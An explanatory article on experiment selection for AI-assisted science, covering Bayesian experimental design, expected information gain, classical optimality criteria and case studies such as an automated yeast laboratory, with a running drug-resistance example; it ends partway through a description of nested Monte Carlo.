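# Choosing the next experiment: how AI systems estimate information, benefit and cost, and take direction from scientists

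## The decision and what it needs

Experiment selection means deciding which experiment to run next when a laboratory lacks the money, time or equipment to run them all. Statisticians call it experimental design, and it draws heavily on economics and decision theory. It has become a practical problem for AI because machines now speed up some parts of research far more than others. AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, can take on most of a research project, from having the idea to writing the paper. But *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, points out that confirming a hypothesis at the bench remains a physical constraint. If a system proposes fifty experiments in an afternoon, a person or program still has to choose which one to run first.

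Each of the fifty is a candidate experiment, meaning one that the laboratory could run next and that is described in enough detail for someone to predict its possible outcomes and cost.

### Choosing before the result exists

A laboratory has to commit money to an experiment before it can tell from the result whether the experiment was worth running. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the statistical methods, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) treat the outcome as a random variable until the experiment has run. They do so even when the process under study is not random, because the experimenter is still uncertain about it and would have no need to run the experiment if they could predict the outcome exactly.

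A ranking therefore has to weigh every result an experiment might produce, even though only one will occur. A good choice can still lead to a dull result, so one dull result is poor evidence that the choice was bad.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave separate names to the problems before and after the result. Terminal analysis is choosing what to do once the data are in, based only on the result that occurred. Preposterior analysis is choosing the experiment itself, and all ranking of experiments is a form of it. For each possible result, the experimenter works out the best action and its expected value, then averages those values, weighted by the probability of each result.

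### A running example

Suppose a company has a cell line that survives a drug that should kill it. Hypothesis H is that a certain gene makes the cell line resistant. Based on the evidence so far, H has a probability of 0.5. The company could launch a development programme that relies on H. Launching gains $60,000 if H is true and loses $40,000 if H is false, and not launching yields nothing. Before deciding, the company can run one of four candidate experiments.

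| Candidate | What it is | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A quick assay | $1,000 | Gives the right answer about H 70% of the time, whether H is true or false |
| B | A gene knockout: disable the gene and see whether the resistance goes | $8,000 | Gives the right answer about H 95% of the time, whether H is true or false |
| C | An instrument reading | $500 | Takes one of eight values, all equally likely, whatever is true |
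| D | A transporter test | $2,000 | Settles which of two equally likely transporters (proteins that move substances across the cell membrane) carries the drug; the launch does not depend on the answer |

The figures are fictional, and small enough to check by hand.

### What the choice takes

Raiffa and Schlaifer open their book by listing the basic data that any such decision requires: the possible final actions (here, launch or don't), the possible states of the world (H true or H false), the possible experiments, their possible outcomes, a number for how good each combination of these would be, and probabilities for the states and outcomes. Ranking experiments therefore requires hypotheses with prior probabilities, forecasts of the outcomes, a measure of benefit, a cost, and a rule that combines them.

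A prior is the probability that a scientist or program assigns to a hypothesis before seeing a result, and a posterior is the probability after seeing it. Calculating the posterior from the prior requires an outcome forecast, which is the probability of each possible result if a given hypothesis is true. Statisticians call this the likelihood. For candidate A, the forecast is a 70% chance of a positive result if H is true and 30% if H is false.

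Bayes' theorem turns a prior and a forecast into a posterior. Picture 200 companies in the same position, with H true for 100 of them and false for the other 100. All of them run assay A. Of the 100 for which H is true, 70 get a positive result, and of the 100 for which it is false, 30 get one. So among the 100 companies holding a positive result, H is true for 70. In symbols:

P(H | positive) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

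The posterior is then the prior for the next result. A second positive from the same assay would raise the probability of H from 0.70 to about 0.84, if its errors are independent of the first test's.

The assay's 70% accuracy equals the probability that H is true after a positive result only because the prior was 0.5. If the company had started with a prior of 0.1, the same result would have raised the probability of H to only 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21. A program that uses the assay's accuracy as the posterior will therefore make its largest errors on hypotheses with low priors.

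The benefit of an experiment can mean at least two things. One is knowledge, usually measured using entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a set of possibilities with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and so does H when its probability is 0.5. The entropy of H falls to 0.88 bits at a probability of 0.70, 0.29 bits at 0.95, and zero at certainty. The expected information gain of an experiment is the average drop in entropy that a forecaster predicts from it.

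The other kind of benefit is a better decision, measured by expected value, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Launching now has an expected value of 0.5 × $60,000 − 0.5 × $40,000 = $10,000, and not launching has an expected value of zero, so without further evidence the company should launch. The expected value of sample information is how much higher the expected value would be if the company saw the experiment's result before deciding.

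The decision also needs an estimate of cost, in the same unit as the benefit so that one can be subtracted from the other. That unit need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that the number of patients cured, or of hours spent on research, may work just as well, provided that each additional unit is worth about as much as the last.

Last comes the rule. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how AI-assisted science should support its claims, gives one for automated laboratories. Its rule is to pick the experiment with the highest score, where

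score = expected utility + η × information − λ × cost − κ × risk

The Greek letters are exchange rates that convert each quantity into units of utility. The first, η, sets the value of a bit of information, and the other two do the same for a dollar spent and a unit of danger. Most of the judgement lies in choosing these three numbers, even though the formula looks objective. If η is large, the laboratory will pursue information whether or not anybody needs it, and if λ is large, it will run whatever is cheapest.

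At least four simpler rules sound sensible. The company could run the experiment whose result is hardest to predict, on the grounds that a predictable result teaches nothing. It could run the one that would remove the most uncertainty, the one with the most decision value per dollar, or the one with the most decision value after subtracting its cost. In the table above, A, B, C and D each come first under a different one of these rules, so the choice of rule matters at least as much as the arithmetic.

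### Where the rules come from

The oldest of these ideas is value per unit of cost. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce measured gravity with pendulums for the United States Coast Survey, and in 1879 his short note on the economy of research appeared as an appendix to the Survey's *Report of the Superintendent*. Peirce wanted to know how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given outlay of money, time and energy. He proposed calculating each study's ratio of utility to cost, which he called its economic urgency, and putting the money into the study with the highest ratio. As that study advances, its urgency falls. When its urgency has fallen to that of the next study, the two should go forward together, and so on down the list.

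Peirce measured ignorance by the probable error of a result, r, and assumed that each extra bit of precision costs more than the last, as it does when precision comes from averaging repeated observations. On his assumptions the urgency is

(h / k) × r⁴ / √(a + r²)

where h stands for the value of the answer, k for the cost of the work, and a is a constant. Doubling the value of the answer doubles the urgency. Doubling the ignorance multiplies it by somewhere between 8 and 16. This is a strong argument for new questions over old ones, though it does lean on those assumptions. Peirce also applied the theory to his own bench, asking how to divide a fixed amount of time between swinging a pendulum with its heavy end up and with its heavy end down. And he noted, rather drily, that the whole theory supposes the investigator wants the truth, the economics of seeking personal distinction being entirely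 different.

In a later passage, *Economy of Research*, Peirce added a stopping point. As information becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises ever more slowly and its cost ever faster, so past some point further work is not worth its cost. On some subjects, no work is. Wible (1994) thinks a case can be made, in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, that the 1879 note was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

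The information rule came from statistics. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, devised for communication, to experiments, using a prior over the unknown quantities. He was considering experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Much of science has that aim, but the measure therefore doesn't distinguish questions that somebody needs answered from questions that nobody does.

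Five years later, Raiffa and Schlaifer brought the decision back into the analysis. They defined the value of sample information, subtracted the cost of getting it, and called the difference the net gain of sampling. They proved that an experimenter who maximizes this net gain also maximizes expected utility, as long as total utility is the payoff of the final action minus the cost of the experiment. The net gain is also called net value.

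Peirce divided value by cost, Lindley measured knowledge without putting a price on it, and Raiffa and Schlaifer subtracted cost from value. These rules answer versions of the same question, and a program that uses one of them also adopts the assumption behind it about what research is for.

### The loop

A laboratory seldom makes this choice only once. The work goes round in a loop:

propose → rank → run → update → rank again

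Someone proposes hypotheses and candidate experiments. The laboratory ranks the candidates, runs the top one, updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem and then ranks again, because the old ranking is out of date. Suppose the company runs assay A and gets a positive result. The probability of H is now 0.70, and the expected value of launching has risen from $10,000 to $30,000. The knockout costs the same as before, but the decision it could improve has changed, so its old score no longer applies. New candidates can also be added to the list at this point.

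Scientists can choose experiments one at a time or fix the whole series at the start. Rainforth and colleagues find the step-by-step approach usually more effective, since each choice can draw on all the earlier results. They warn that, at every step, the method works only as well as the underlying model matches the process that generates the data. Where nobody can build an accurate model, they think a rule of thumb may work better.

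The first step, choosing which options are worth analysing, has always been the least formal. Raiffa and Schlaifer held that this choice necessarily relies on intuition, and that formal methods should come afterwards, and only where the decision maker expects them to be worthwhile. Language models have changed this step more than any other, because they can propose options faster than any group of scientists.

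### Where AI systems stand in the loop

How much of the rest a machine does depends on the kind of machine. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey from August of that year, sorts the systems into four overlapping kinds:

- An AI scientific assistant helps with particular jobs, such as searching the literature or analysing data, under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system plans and carries out long computational workflows but need not touch the physical world. Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, is an example.
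- A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments in a closed cycle within a defined domain, as A-Lab does in making inorganic materials.
- An AI Scientist also forms hypotheses of its own and revises them in the light of the results. King counts Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, as the first.

King also grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2 a system may propose experiments, but people do much of the selecting and approving. The ranking decision moves from people to the system at level 3, where the system selects and runs experiments itself, within a question and a set of possible experiments that people have defined. At level 4 the system also frames subsidiary questions within a broad domain, and at level 5 it finds the important problems itself.

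A self-driving laboratory belongs at level 3 by King's definition. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* describes these laboratories more modestly, as mainly automating the execution of experiments while a human still decides whether a proposed design is feasible, useful and scientifically informative. Both accounts can be right, since a robot may choose freely among temperatures and mixing ratios but still need a person to approve a new kind of experiment. King observes that even when the machine chooses, people have largely determined its instruments, materials, objective and available actions, as well as the language in which it can state a hypothesis.

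## Setting out the hypotheses, the candidates and their predicted outcomes

The proposing step of the loop should produce a grid that lists the rival hypotheses down one side, each with its prior probability, and the candidate experiments along the top. Each cell holds the result predicted for that experiment if that hypothesis is true, including how much the result might vary. Every ranking method works from this grid, so careful calculation later cannot correct errors in it.

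### Rival hypotheses

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin argued that a researcher with a single theory grows attached to it, as a parent does to a child. The researcher then dwells on the facts that fit, neglects the ones that don't, and ends up forcing the facts to suit the theory. Chamberlin's remedy was to start with several hypotheses, knowing that some would fail. A program doesn't get attached to a theory, but it still needs more than one hypothesis so that it has something to compare a result against.

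Chamberlin also pointed out that several causes may act together. Geologists argued over whether rivers, glaciers or a sagging crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes, and he thought all three had contributed. This complicates the grid, because Bayes' theorem divides probability among hypotheses that exclude one another. If two genes could each cause resistance, then "the first only", "the second only" and "both" each need their own row. Three possible causes give seven combinations and ten give 1,023, so someone has to shorten the list.

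The priors must add up to one. They can come from how often similar hypotheses have held up in earlier tests, or from how well each one fits the existing data. If neither is available, equal priors are a reasonable start.

### Where the rivals disagree

In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) turned Chamberlin's advice into a routine. A scientist devises alternative hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, runs it cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt suggested asking which hypothesis each proposed experiment could disprove.

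Bayes' theorem gives the same advice in graded form. The odds on H after a result are the odds before it, multiplied by

P(result | H true) / P(result | H false)

If that ratio is 1 for every possible result, the experiment cannot change the odds. The table shows three tests the company in the running example might consider. The starting probability of H, the hypothesis that a certain gene makes the cells resistant, is 0.5.

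| Test | Chance of a positive if H is true | Chance of a positive if H is false | P(H) after a positive | P(H) after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the cells the drug again and see whether they survive | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | cannot happen |
| Check that the gene is active | 100% | 80% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Knock out the gene (candidate B) | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The survival test tells us nothing about H, because the cells are resistant whatever the reason and will survive whether or not H is true. The activity test is a little better. A negative result would rule out H, but the chance of one is only 10%, and a positive result would barely change the probability of H. Candidate C, the instrument reading, is as uninformative as the survival test because its result doesn't depend on H either.

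When the result is a measurement, the gap between two forecasts has to be judged against the scatter between repeated runs. Suppose H predicts that 20% of the cells will survive after the knockout, while a rival predicts 80%. One run will nearly always tell them apart if repeated runs scatter by 10 percentage points, but often won't if they scatter by 60. The average of four independent runs has half the scatter of a single run, so a forecast has to state the number of replicates.

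A system also has to make its forecast before it sees the result. Platt tells a story, possibly apocryphal, of a chemistry professor who explained why one bond was longer than another and, when told it was actually shorter, explained that just as easily. A theory that can explain either result doesn't predict which one will occur. Language models are good at producing fluent explanations, so a system that asks a model to interpret a result without first asking it to predict one can make the same mistake.

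### None of the above

Bayes' theorem gives no probability to a hypothesis missing from the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who believes that each dish has a 1% chance of carrying Salmonella if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. With even priors and only those two hypotheses, the odds that the kitchen is breaking the rules are 0.2⁵ to 0.01⁵, or 3.2 million to one. Yet even in a kitchen that breaks the rules, the chance of five positives is only about 1 in 3,000. She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated. If she had given that hypothesis a prior of 1% before testing, its probability after the five positives would be about 98%.

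The usual protection against omitting the true hypothesis is to add a catch-all, which covers everything not on the list. In a 1962 discussion, reprinted on a statistics blog as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician Leonard Savage said one can always complete a list by adding "something else", with a small prior probability and an admittedly vague forecast of the outcome. George Barnard objected that nobody knows the probability of a penny landing heads given "something else".

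The inspector's example supports Barnard's point. Suppose she replaces the contaminated strips with an unspecified "something else", again with a prior of 1%. If its forecast makes all 32 possible sequences of five results equally likely, its probability after five positives is 66%. If the forecast instead makes every number of positives from zero to five equally likely, the probability is 91%. Both forecasts are reasonable ways to represent ignorance. With either one, the inspector could tell that her list was inadequate, which she could not do with her original list. The catch-all is therefore more useful for detecting an inadequate list than as a precise input to the ranking. A laboratory could set the catch-all's prior from how often the true explanation in past projects was missing from the first list, and spread its forecast widely over the possible outcomes. If the catch-all's probability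 rises, the next step is to find new hypotheses.

When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn split it off from the catch-all and leave the ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. They represent the catch-all with sets of probabilities to avoid committing to a single number. A reply, *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021), proves that their scheme loses the standard guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a revised version that keeps a form of it. The guarantee concerns the long run, so its absence matters less than a missing hypothesis to a laboratory that can run only a dozen experiments.

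The catch-all also limits Platt's method. As *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues, eliminating rivals until one hypothesis remains does not justify believing it if there is reason to think there are plausible alternatives that nobody has thought of.

In the running example, the catch-all sits inside "H is false". Suppose the company divides that 0.5 into 0.45 for a second gene and 0.05 for something else. If the second gene is responsible, the knockout never removes the resistance. If something else is, the company has no idea what will happen and forecasts even odds. The chance of a positive when H is false is then

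(0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.05

which is the 5% error rate in the table. A positive result would put H at 0.95, the second gene at zero and something else at 0.05. All the remaining doubt would concern explanations that nobody has named. Repeating the knockout might not reduce it, since an unknown cause that misled the company once could easily do so again.

### Where the forecasts come from

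The numbers in the cells can come from a mechanistic model, a statistical model or a language model. A mechanistic model uses equations or a simulation to compute the outcome from the supposed causes. It suits this task well because a scientist can swap one hypothesis for another and rerun the same experiment in the model. Varying the uncertain parameters gives the spread of predicted outcomes. The model can also predict the results of untried experiments, but it will be wrong about anything its builders left out.

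A statistical model learns from past runs. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the outcomes at all possible settings as jointly normal, with strong correlations between similar settings. Suppose yields average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and one precise run at 30°C gave 70. If the correlation between 30°C and 32°C is 0.9, the forecast for 32°C is 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 4.4. At 60°C, where the correlation might be 0.1, the past run barely changes the forecast, which is 52 with a standard deviation of nearly 10. A major advantage of the method is that its forecasts become more uncertain far from the data. But a single fitted model forecasts the result at a setting, not the result *if H is true*, so the laboratory needs a model for each rival explanation to distinguish between them.

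A language model can offer a forecast for anything a scientist can describe in words, including a one-off gene knockout with no simulator or past runs. *AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that a chat model working alone draws on text that ends at a cutoff date, cannot identify where an answer came from, and sometimes produces fluent but false answers. The probabilities a model gives need testing before anyone relies on them.

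A simulator is best where scientists already trust it, and a statistical model where many similar runs exist. For new kinds of experiment, often only a language model or a human expert can give an estimate. These sources also work well together. For example, a language model can propose the outcome expected under each rival hypothesis, and the scatter in past assays can be used to estimate the spread around that outcome.

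### The Chalmers yeast laboratory

A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, announced in September 2026, automates much of this step. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, began with a database of about 60,000 facts about the traits and metabolism of baker's yeast. They searched it with inductive logic programming, a method that finds logical rules covering many examples, and obtained 735 rules, which they call logic programs. One rule picks out cells with reduced resistance to lithium at a stated dose.

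A linear regression then linked the rules to amino acid levels in yeast strains that each lack one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses across 16 amino acids. For instance, the lithium rule was associated with low arginine, so the hypothesis was that feeding the cells arginine would restore their resistance.

For each amino acid, the system picked the hypothesis with the largest regression weight. Agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, drafted several plans, chose one and translated it into instructions for the robots. People had set the system's scope and limits. They also prepared stock solutions, moved some plates and files by hand, and checked every plan for safety. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) quotes King, the study's senior author, as saying that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities.

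Each experiment included a control amino acid that the regression had not linked to the trait. The control tested the rival hypothesis that almost any added amino acid would have the same effect.

| Added nutrient and stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific to that nutrient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
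| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine, high sucrose | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |

The aminoadipate hypothesis came from a second round, in which the system analysed its own measurements from the formic acid experiment. Aminoadipate partly rescued the stressed cells, raising growth by about 7% per millimole per litre relative to the separate effects of the two chemicals. Each chemical is very toxic to yeast on its own, so part of this increase may be a saturation effect.

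Brunnsåker and colleagues report several interactions as new, including those of arginine with caffeine and glutamate with spermine. However, of the seven first-round experiments, five had a clear effect, and only two of those went in the predicted direction. Random guessing would do about as well, although seven experiments are too few to judge the method.

Part of the trouble was that each hypothesis rested on the unstated assumption that feeding the cells a nutrient would raise its level inside them. Brunnsåker and colleagues found that this had not reliably happened in the two glutamate experiments or the glutamine one, so those experiments did not properly test the hypotheses behind them.

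The system predicted only the direction of each effect, without probabilities or spreads, and chose what to test by regression weight. According to King, the earlier yeast robot Adam did more of what Platt wanted. It represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to discriminate among them, and revised their probabilities afterwards. Brunnsåker and colleagues leave selection by information gain to future work. Their system did avoid one experiment, on whether proline lowers resistance to formic acid, by searching its records and finding that an earlier control had already covered it and showed no sign of the predicted drop.

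### From an intention to an experiment

An instruction such as "find out which component matters" could mean a quick check or a month's work, and nobody can score it until someone decides which. In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much that decision matters. They wrote 30 synthetic research problems in which a machine-learning model has improved and any of six components might be responsible. Each experiment switches off one or more components and repeats the run 2 to 12 times, which gives 693 possible designs (63 sets of components × 11 replicate counts).

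Their outcome forecast for each component centres on 1 if removing it would remove the improvement and on 0 if it wouldn't. The spread parameter is 0.55 × √(5/n) for n replicates, so it falls from 0.87 with two replicates to 0.36 with twelve. The cost, in abstract units, is

cost = 1 + 0.6 × (components switched off) + 0.35 × n

and the budget is 4, 6 or 8. A design's value is its expected information gain divided by its cost, or zero if it exceeds the budget. If an instruction fits several designs, the score averages over them. The final score is a percentage of the best affordable design's value.

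Language models scored 13.4% when they had to give only the name of an action, and about 25% when they also had to name a target. When they had to state the components and replicates in full, DeepSeek models scored 74–77% and Qwen models 53–61%. On average, these scores were about 5.7 times the name-only score for DeepSeek and 4.3 times for Qwen.

Those percentages overstate the models' contribution. For name-only answers, the scoring program used only the name and filled in four small default designs, which is why both families got the same 13.4%. Asking for a longer explanation didn't help, because the program ignored it. A random design within the budget would have scored 44.3%, which is a fairer baseline for judging how well the models design experiments. The name-only result is still a useful warning that if an instruction leaves out the design, what can be learned from the experiment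 will depend on defaults someone else chose.

Asking for a prediction as well made no significant difference to the score, but the score ignored predictions, so this is not evidence against writing them down. Arxidin and colleagues also had 18 people compare proposed experiments in 60 other scenarios. Within scenarios, the people's rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 with information per unit of cost. However, 12 of the 18 finished their 48 comparisons and 12 attention checks in under ten minutes, an average of less than ten seconds each.

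### What a candidate's description must contain

A candidate is ready for ranking when its description includes the following, shown here for the knockout:

- **The rivals and their current probabilities**, including the catch-all: H at 0.5, a second gene at 0.45, something else at 0.05.
- **The procedure**, complete enough that two technicians would do the same thing: the cell line, the gene, the drug dose, the controls and the number of replicates.
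- **The possible results**, with the cutoff between them fixed in advance: the resistance goes or it stays.
- **An outcome forecast for every rival**, with its spread and its source: the resistance goes with a probability of 95% under H, 0% under the second gene and 50% under something else.
- **A check that the intervention worked**, such as sequencing the cells to confirm that the gene really is disabled.
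- **What the laboratory already has on file**, in case an old control answers the question.
- **The cost and any approvals**: $8,000, plus a safety review if the laboratory requires one.
- **The decision that the result could change**: whether to launch the programme.

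## Estimating how much an experiment would teach

Once a candidate experiment has rival hypotheses, probabilities and outcome forecasts attached, a program can score how much it would teach. Rainforth and colleagues describe expected information gain (EIG) as the most common score for this, and typically the one that performs best.

### Two ways to calculate it

The first way follows the definition:

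EIG = entropy of the hypotheses now − average entropy of the hypotheses after the result

In the running example, H starts at a probability of 0.5, which is 1 bit of entropy. The knockout (candidate B) would move that probability to either 0.95 or 0.05. Both results leave 0.286 bits of entropy, so the knockout's EIG is 0.714 bits. The quick assay (candidate A) would move the probability to either 0.70 or 0.30, leaving 0.881 bits, so its EIG is only 0.119 bits.

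The second way starts from the result instead:

EIG = entropy of the outcome − average entropy of the outcome if the truth were known

The knockout is equally likely to come out positive or negative, so its outcome has 1 bit of entropy. A scientist who already knew whether H was true still couldn't be sure of the result, because the knockout gives the wrong result 5% of the time. That remaining uncertainty is 0.286 bits, and subtracting it from 1 bit again gives 0.714 bits.

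Foster (2021), in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*, sets out the proof that the two always agree. Write θ for the hypothesis and y for the outcome. Dividing both sides of Bayes' theorem by p(θ) gives

p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y)

We now take the logarithm of each side and average over every pair of hypothesis and outcome, weighting each pair by its probability. The left side becomes the drop in entropy about the hypotheses, and the right side becomes the drop in entropy about the outcome. The right side is often easier to use because it requires only the outcome forecasts, not posteriors.

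A single result can raise the entropy, even though results never raise it on average. If the probability of H had started at 0.9, a negative result from the assay would lower it to 0.79 and raise the entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.73. The company would learn that it had been too confident, which is useful to know. A positive result is about twice as likely and would lower the entropy to 0.27 bits, so on average the assay still removes 0.04 bits. That is a little over a third of what it removes when H starts at 0.5.

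The scores also don't simply add up. Starting from a probability of 0.5, one run of the assay would yield 0.119 bits and two runs would yield 0.219, slightly less than twice as much, because the second run partly repeats the information from the first.

### Subtracting the noise

A program that chose the experiment with the least predictable result would pick candidate C, the instrument reading unrelated to H.

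| Candidate | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy left if H were known | EIG about H | EIG about H and the transporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quick assay | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| B, knockout | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| C, instrument reading | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D, transporter test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reading takes one of eight equally likely values, so its outcome has 3 bits of entropy, three times as much as any other candidate. But knowing whether H is true wouldn't help predict the reading, so all 3 bits are noise, and subtracting them leaves 0 bits of information about H. Outcome entropy also doesn't distinguish the assay from the knockout. Both have 1 bit, although the knockout would provide six times as much information about H.

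*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same mistake with a game of guessing a hidden celebrity. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an outcome entropy of 0.89 bits, because the answer is hard to predict. It would be almost as hard to predict if the questioner knew who the celebrity was, so 0.88 of those bits would remain and the EIG is only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European has a similar outcome entropy, 0.97 bits, but most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing who the person is, so the EIG is 0.80 bits. These numbers are illustrative, but the paper reports that earlier methods for choosing a language model's questions generally made this mistake by assuming noise-free answers, which reduces EIG to outcome entropy.

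Foster shows that ranking experiments by outcome entropy works when every candidate has the same amount of noise. A laboratory choosing where to point one instrument, with the same measurement error everywhere, can therefore skip subtracting the entropy due to noise, but it needs to subtract it when comparing an assay with a knockout, because their noise differs.

What counts as noise also depends on the model. Suppose the eight readings in C varied with the humidity of the room. They would provide information about the room under a model that included humidity, but under the company's present model their variation is pure chance. A low EIG therefore means that the experiment would teach little about the hypotheses *as the model describes them*.

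### Information about what?

Candidate D, the transporter test, has no noise, so its result provides one full bit of information. A program that counts information about everything in its model would rank D first, ahead of the knockout. But the launch doesn't depend on the transporter, so the company would spend $2,000 on a result it has no use for.

We can fix this by specifying the target, meaning what we want the experiment to teach us about. In the second form of EIG, "the truth" then means only the truth about the target, and anything else that affects the result counts as noise. Knowing whether H is true doesn't help predict which transporter carries the drug, so D scores 1 − 1 = 0.

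The knockout's score also depends on the target. It scores 0.714 bits when the target is whether H is true. When the target is which of three explanations is right (H, the second gene or an unknown alternative), it scores 0.807 bits, because it also helps to tell the last two apart. Scores from two programs are comparable only if both used the same target.

In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) show how much the choice of what to learn can affect where to measure. In their example, a substance spreads and drifts from an unknown source, and a scientist can place one sensor. The best position for locating the source is quite different from the best position for predicting the later concentration at a given spot, even though the physics and the sensor are the same.

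Predictions are a useful target when nobody needs the hypotheses themselves. *Expected predictive information gain* measures how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty about future results, averaged over the results that matter. Suppose the company only wanted to predict the knockout's result. If the two tests' errors are independent, the assay and the knockout agree 68% of the time, so the assay gives 0.096 bits about the knockout's result. That is less than the 0.119 bits it gives about H, because the knockout can also be wrong.

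Sometimes it is right to count everything an experiment would teach. A laboratory mapping a cell's biology for many later projects, for example, may well want to know about the transporter. A scientist has to decide what to count, because the formula can't determine it.

### The classical criteria

Statisticians have long judged designs by criteria named after letters of the alphabet. The two best known are simplest to apply when the result depends linearly on the unknown quantities and the prior and noise are Gaussian. A covariance matrix Γ then describes the uncertainty left after the experiment, giving the variance of each unknown and the covariance of each pair. In this setting Γ depends on the design but not on the result, so a program can calculate it before the experiment.

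- D-optimality: choose the design that minimizes log det Γ
- A-optimality: choose the design that minimizes tr Γ

The determinant, det Γ, measures the volume of the region in which the unknowns probably lie. If they are independent, it is the product of their variances. The trace, tr Γ, is the sum of the variances. Huan and colleagues show that in the linear, Gaussian case

EIG = ½ (log₂ det Γ_prior − log₂ det Γ)

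so the D-optimal design is also the one with the highest EIG. A-optimality follows from a different aim, which is to minimize the average squared error of the final estimates.

The two can disagree. Take two independent unknowns, each with a prior variance of 1.

| Design | Variance left in the first | Variance left in the second | Product | Sum | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 3.3 bits |
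| Even | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.3 bits |

EIG favours the narrow design, which nearly settles one unknown but gives no information about the other, while A-optimality favours the even one. *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria* (Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia, 2025) gives this as a reason for caution about EIG. In imaging, EIG could, in the extreme, favour a design that reconstructs a single pixel perfectly and leaves the rest of the picture blurred.

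A-optimality's own weakness is that it depends on the units. If the scientist measured the first unknown in a unit ten times smaller, its variances would be a hundred times larger. The sums would become 2 for the narrow design and 20.2 for the even one, and the ranking would reverse. EIG wouldn't change. Squared error is therefore a good guide only when the units reflect how much an error in each quantity matters.

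### Distances other than entropy

Entropy does not depend on how far apart the possible values are. If a result narrows an unknown temperature to two equally likely values, the remaining entropy is one bit whether those values are 20°C and 21°C or 20°C and 80°C.

Helin and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance instead. If the prior were a heap of sand to be reshaped into the posterior, the distance would reflect how much sand has to move and how far. An experiment scores well if, on average, its result would move a lot of probability a long way. In the two-design example, the squared version of this score is 1.8 for the narrow design and 2.2 for the even one. Changing the units would reverse this ranking, so the score has the same weakness as A-optimality.

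Another criticism of EIG is that it is sensitive to rare events. EIG is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, which depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and that ratio can become very large where one probability is tiny. *Beyond Expected Information Gain* (Wu, Liang and Yang, 2026) demonstrates this by comparing a standard bell curve with a copy in which 1% of the values lie near 10, far from the rest. In samples of 1,000, the Kullback–Leibler estimate rose almost linearly with the number of rare values in the sample, so it varied widely from one trial to the next. Wasserstein distance and a related measure, energy distance, rose more gradually.

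Wu and colleagues also prove that one such alternative, maximum mean discrepancy with a bounded kernel, changes only a little when the prior or the outcome forecasts are slightly wrong. They need extra conditions, such as a prior with thin tails, to prove the same for Wasserstein and energy distance. This stability is useful when the forecasts are rough, but a measure that plays down rare results is a poor choice when the scientist is looking for one.

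None of this matters much for the company, because there is no natural distance between one gene and another, and the knockout scores higher than the assay on any reasonable measure. A technician could make the knockout's results equivalent to the assay's by flipping 28% of them at random. Helin and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement that an experiment never score below a degraded copy of itself. Measures that meet this requirement can disagree only about pairs in which neither experiment is a degraded copy of the other.

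### When there are too many outcomes to list

When there are only a few hypotheses and outcomes, a program can calculate EIG exactly by adding up the terms. For example, twenty hypotheses and fifty candidate experiments with five possible outcomes each require 5,000 forecasts, which a computer can easily handle. The calculation becomes difficult when the result is a continuous measurement or the unknowns can take infinitely many values.

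The standard approach is nested Monte Carlo, which replaces the sums with random samples:

1. Draw a value θ from the prior and simulate a result y from it.
2. Calculate how probable y was, given that θ.
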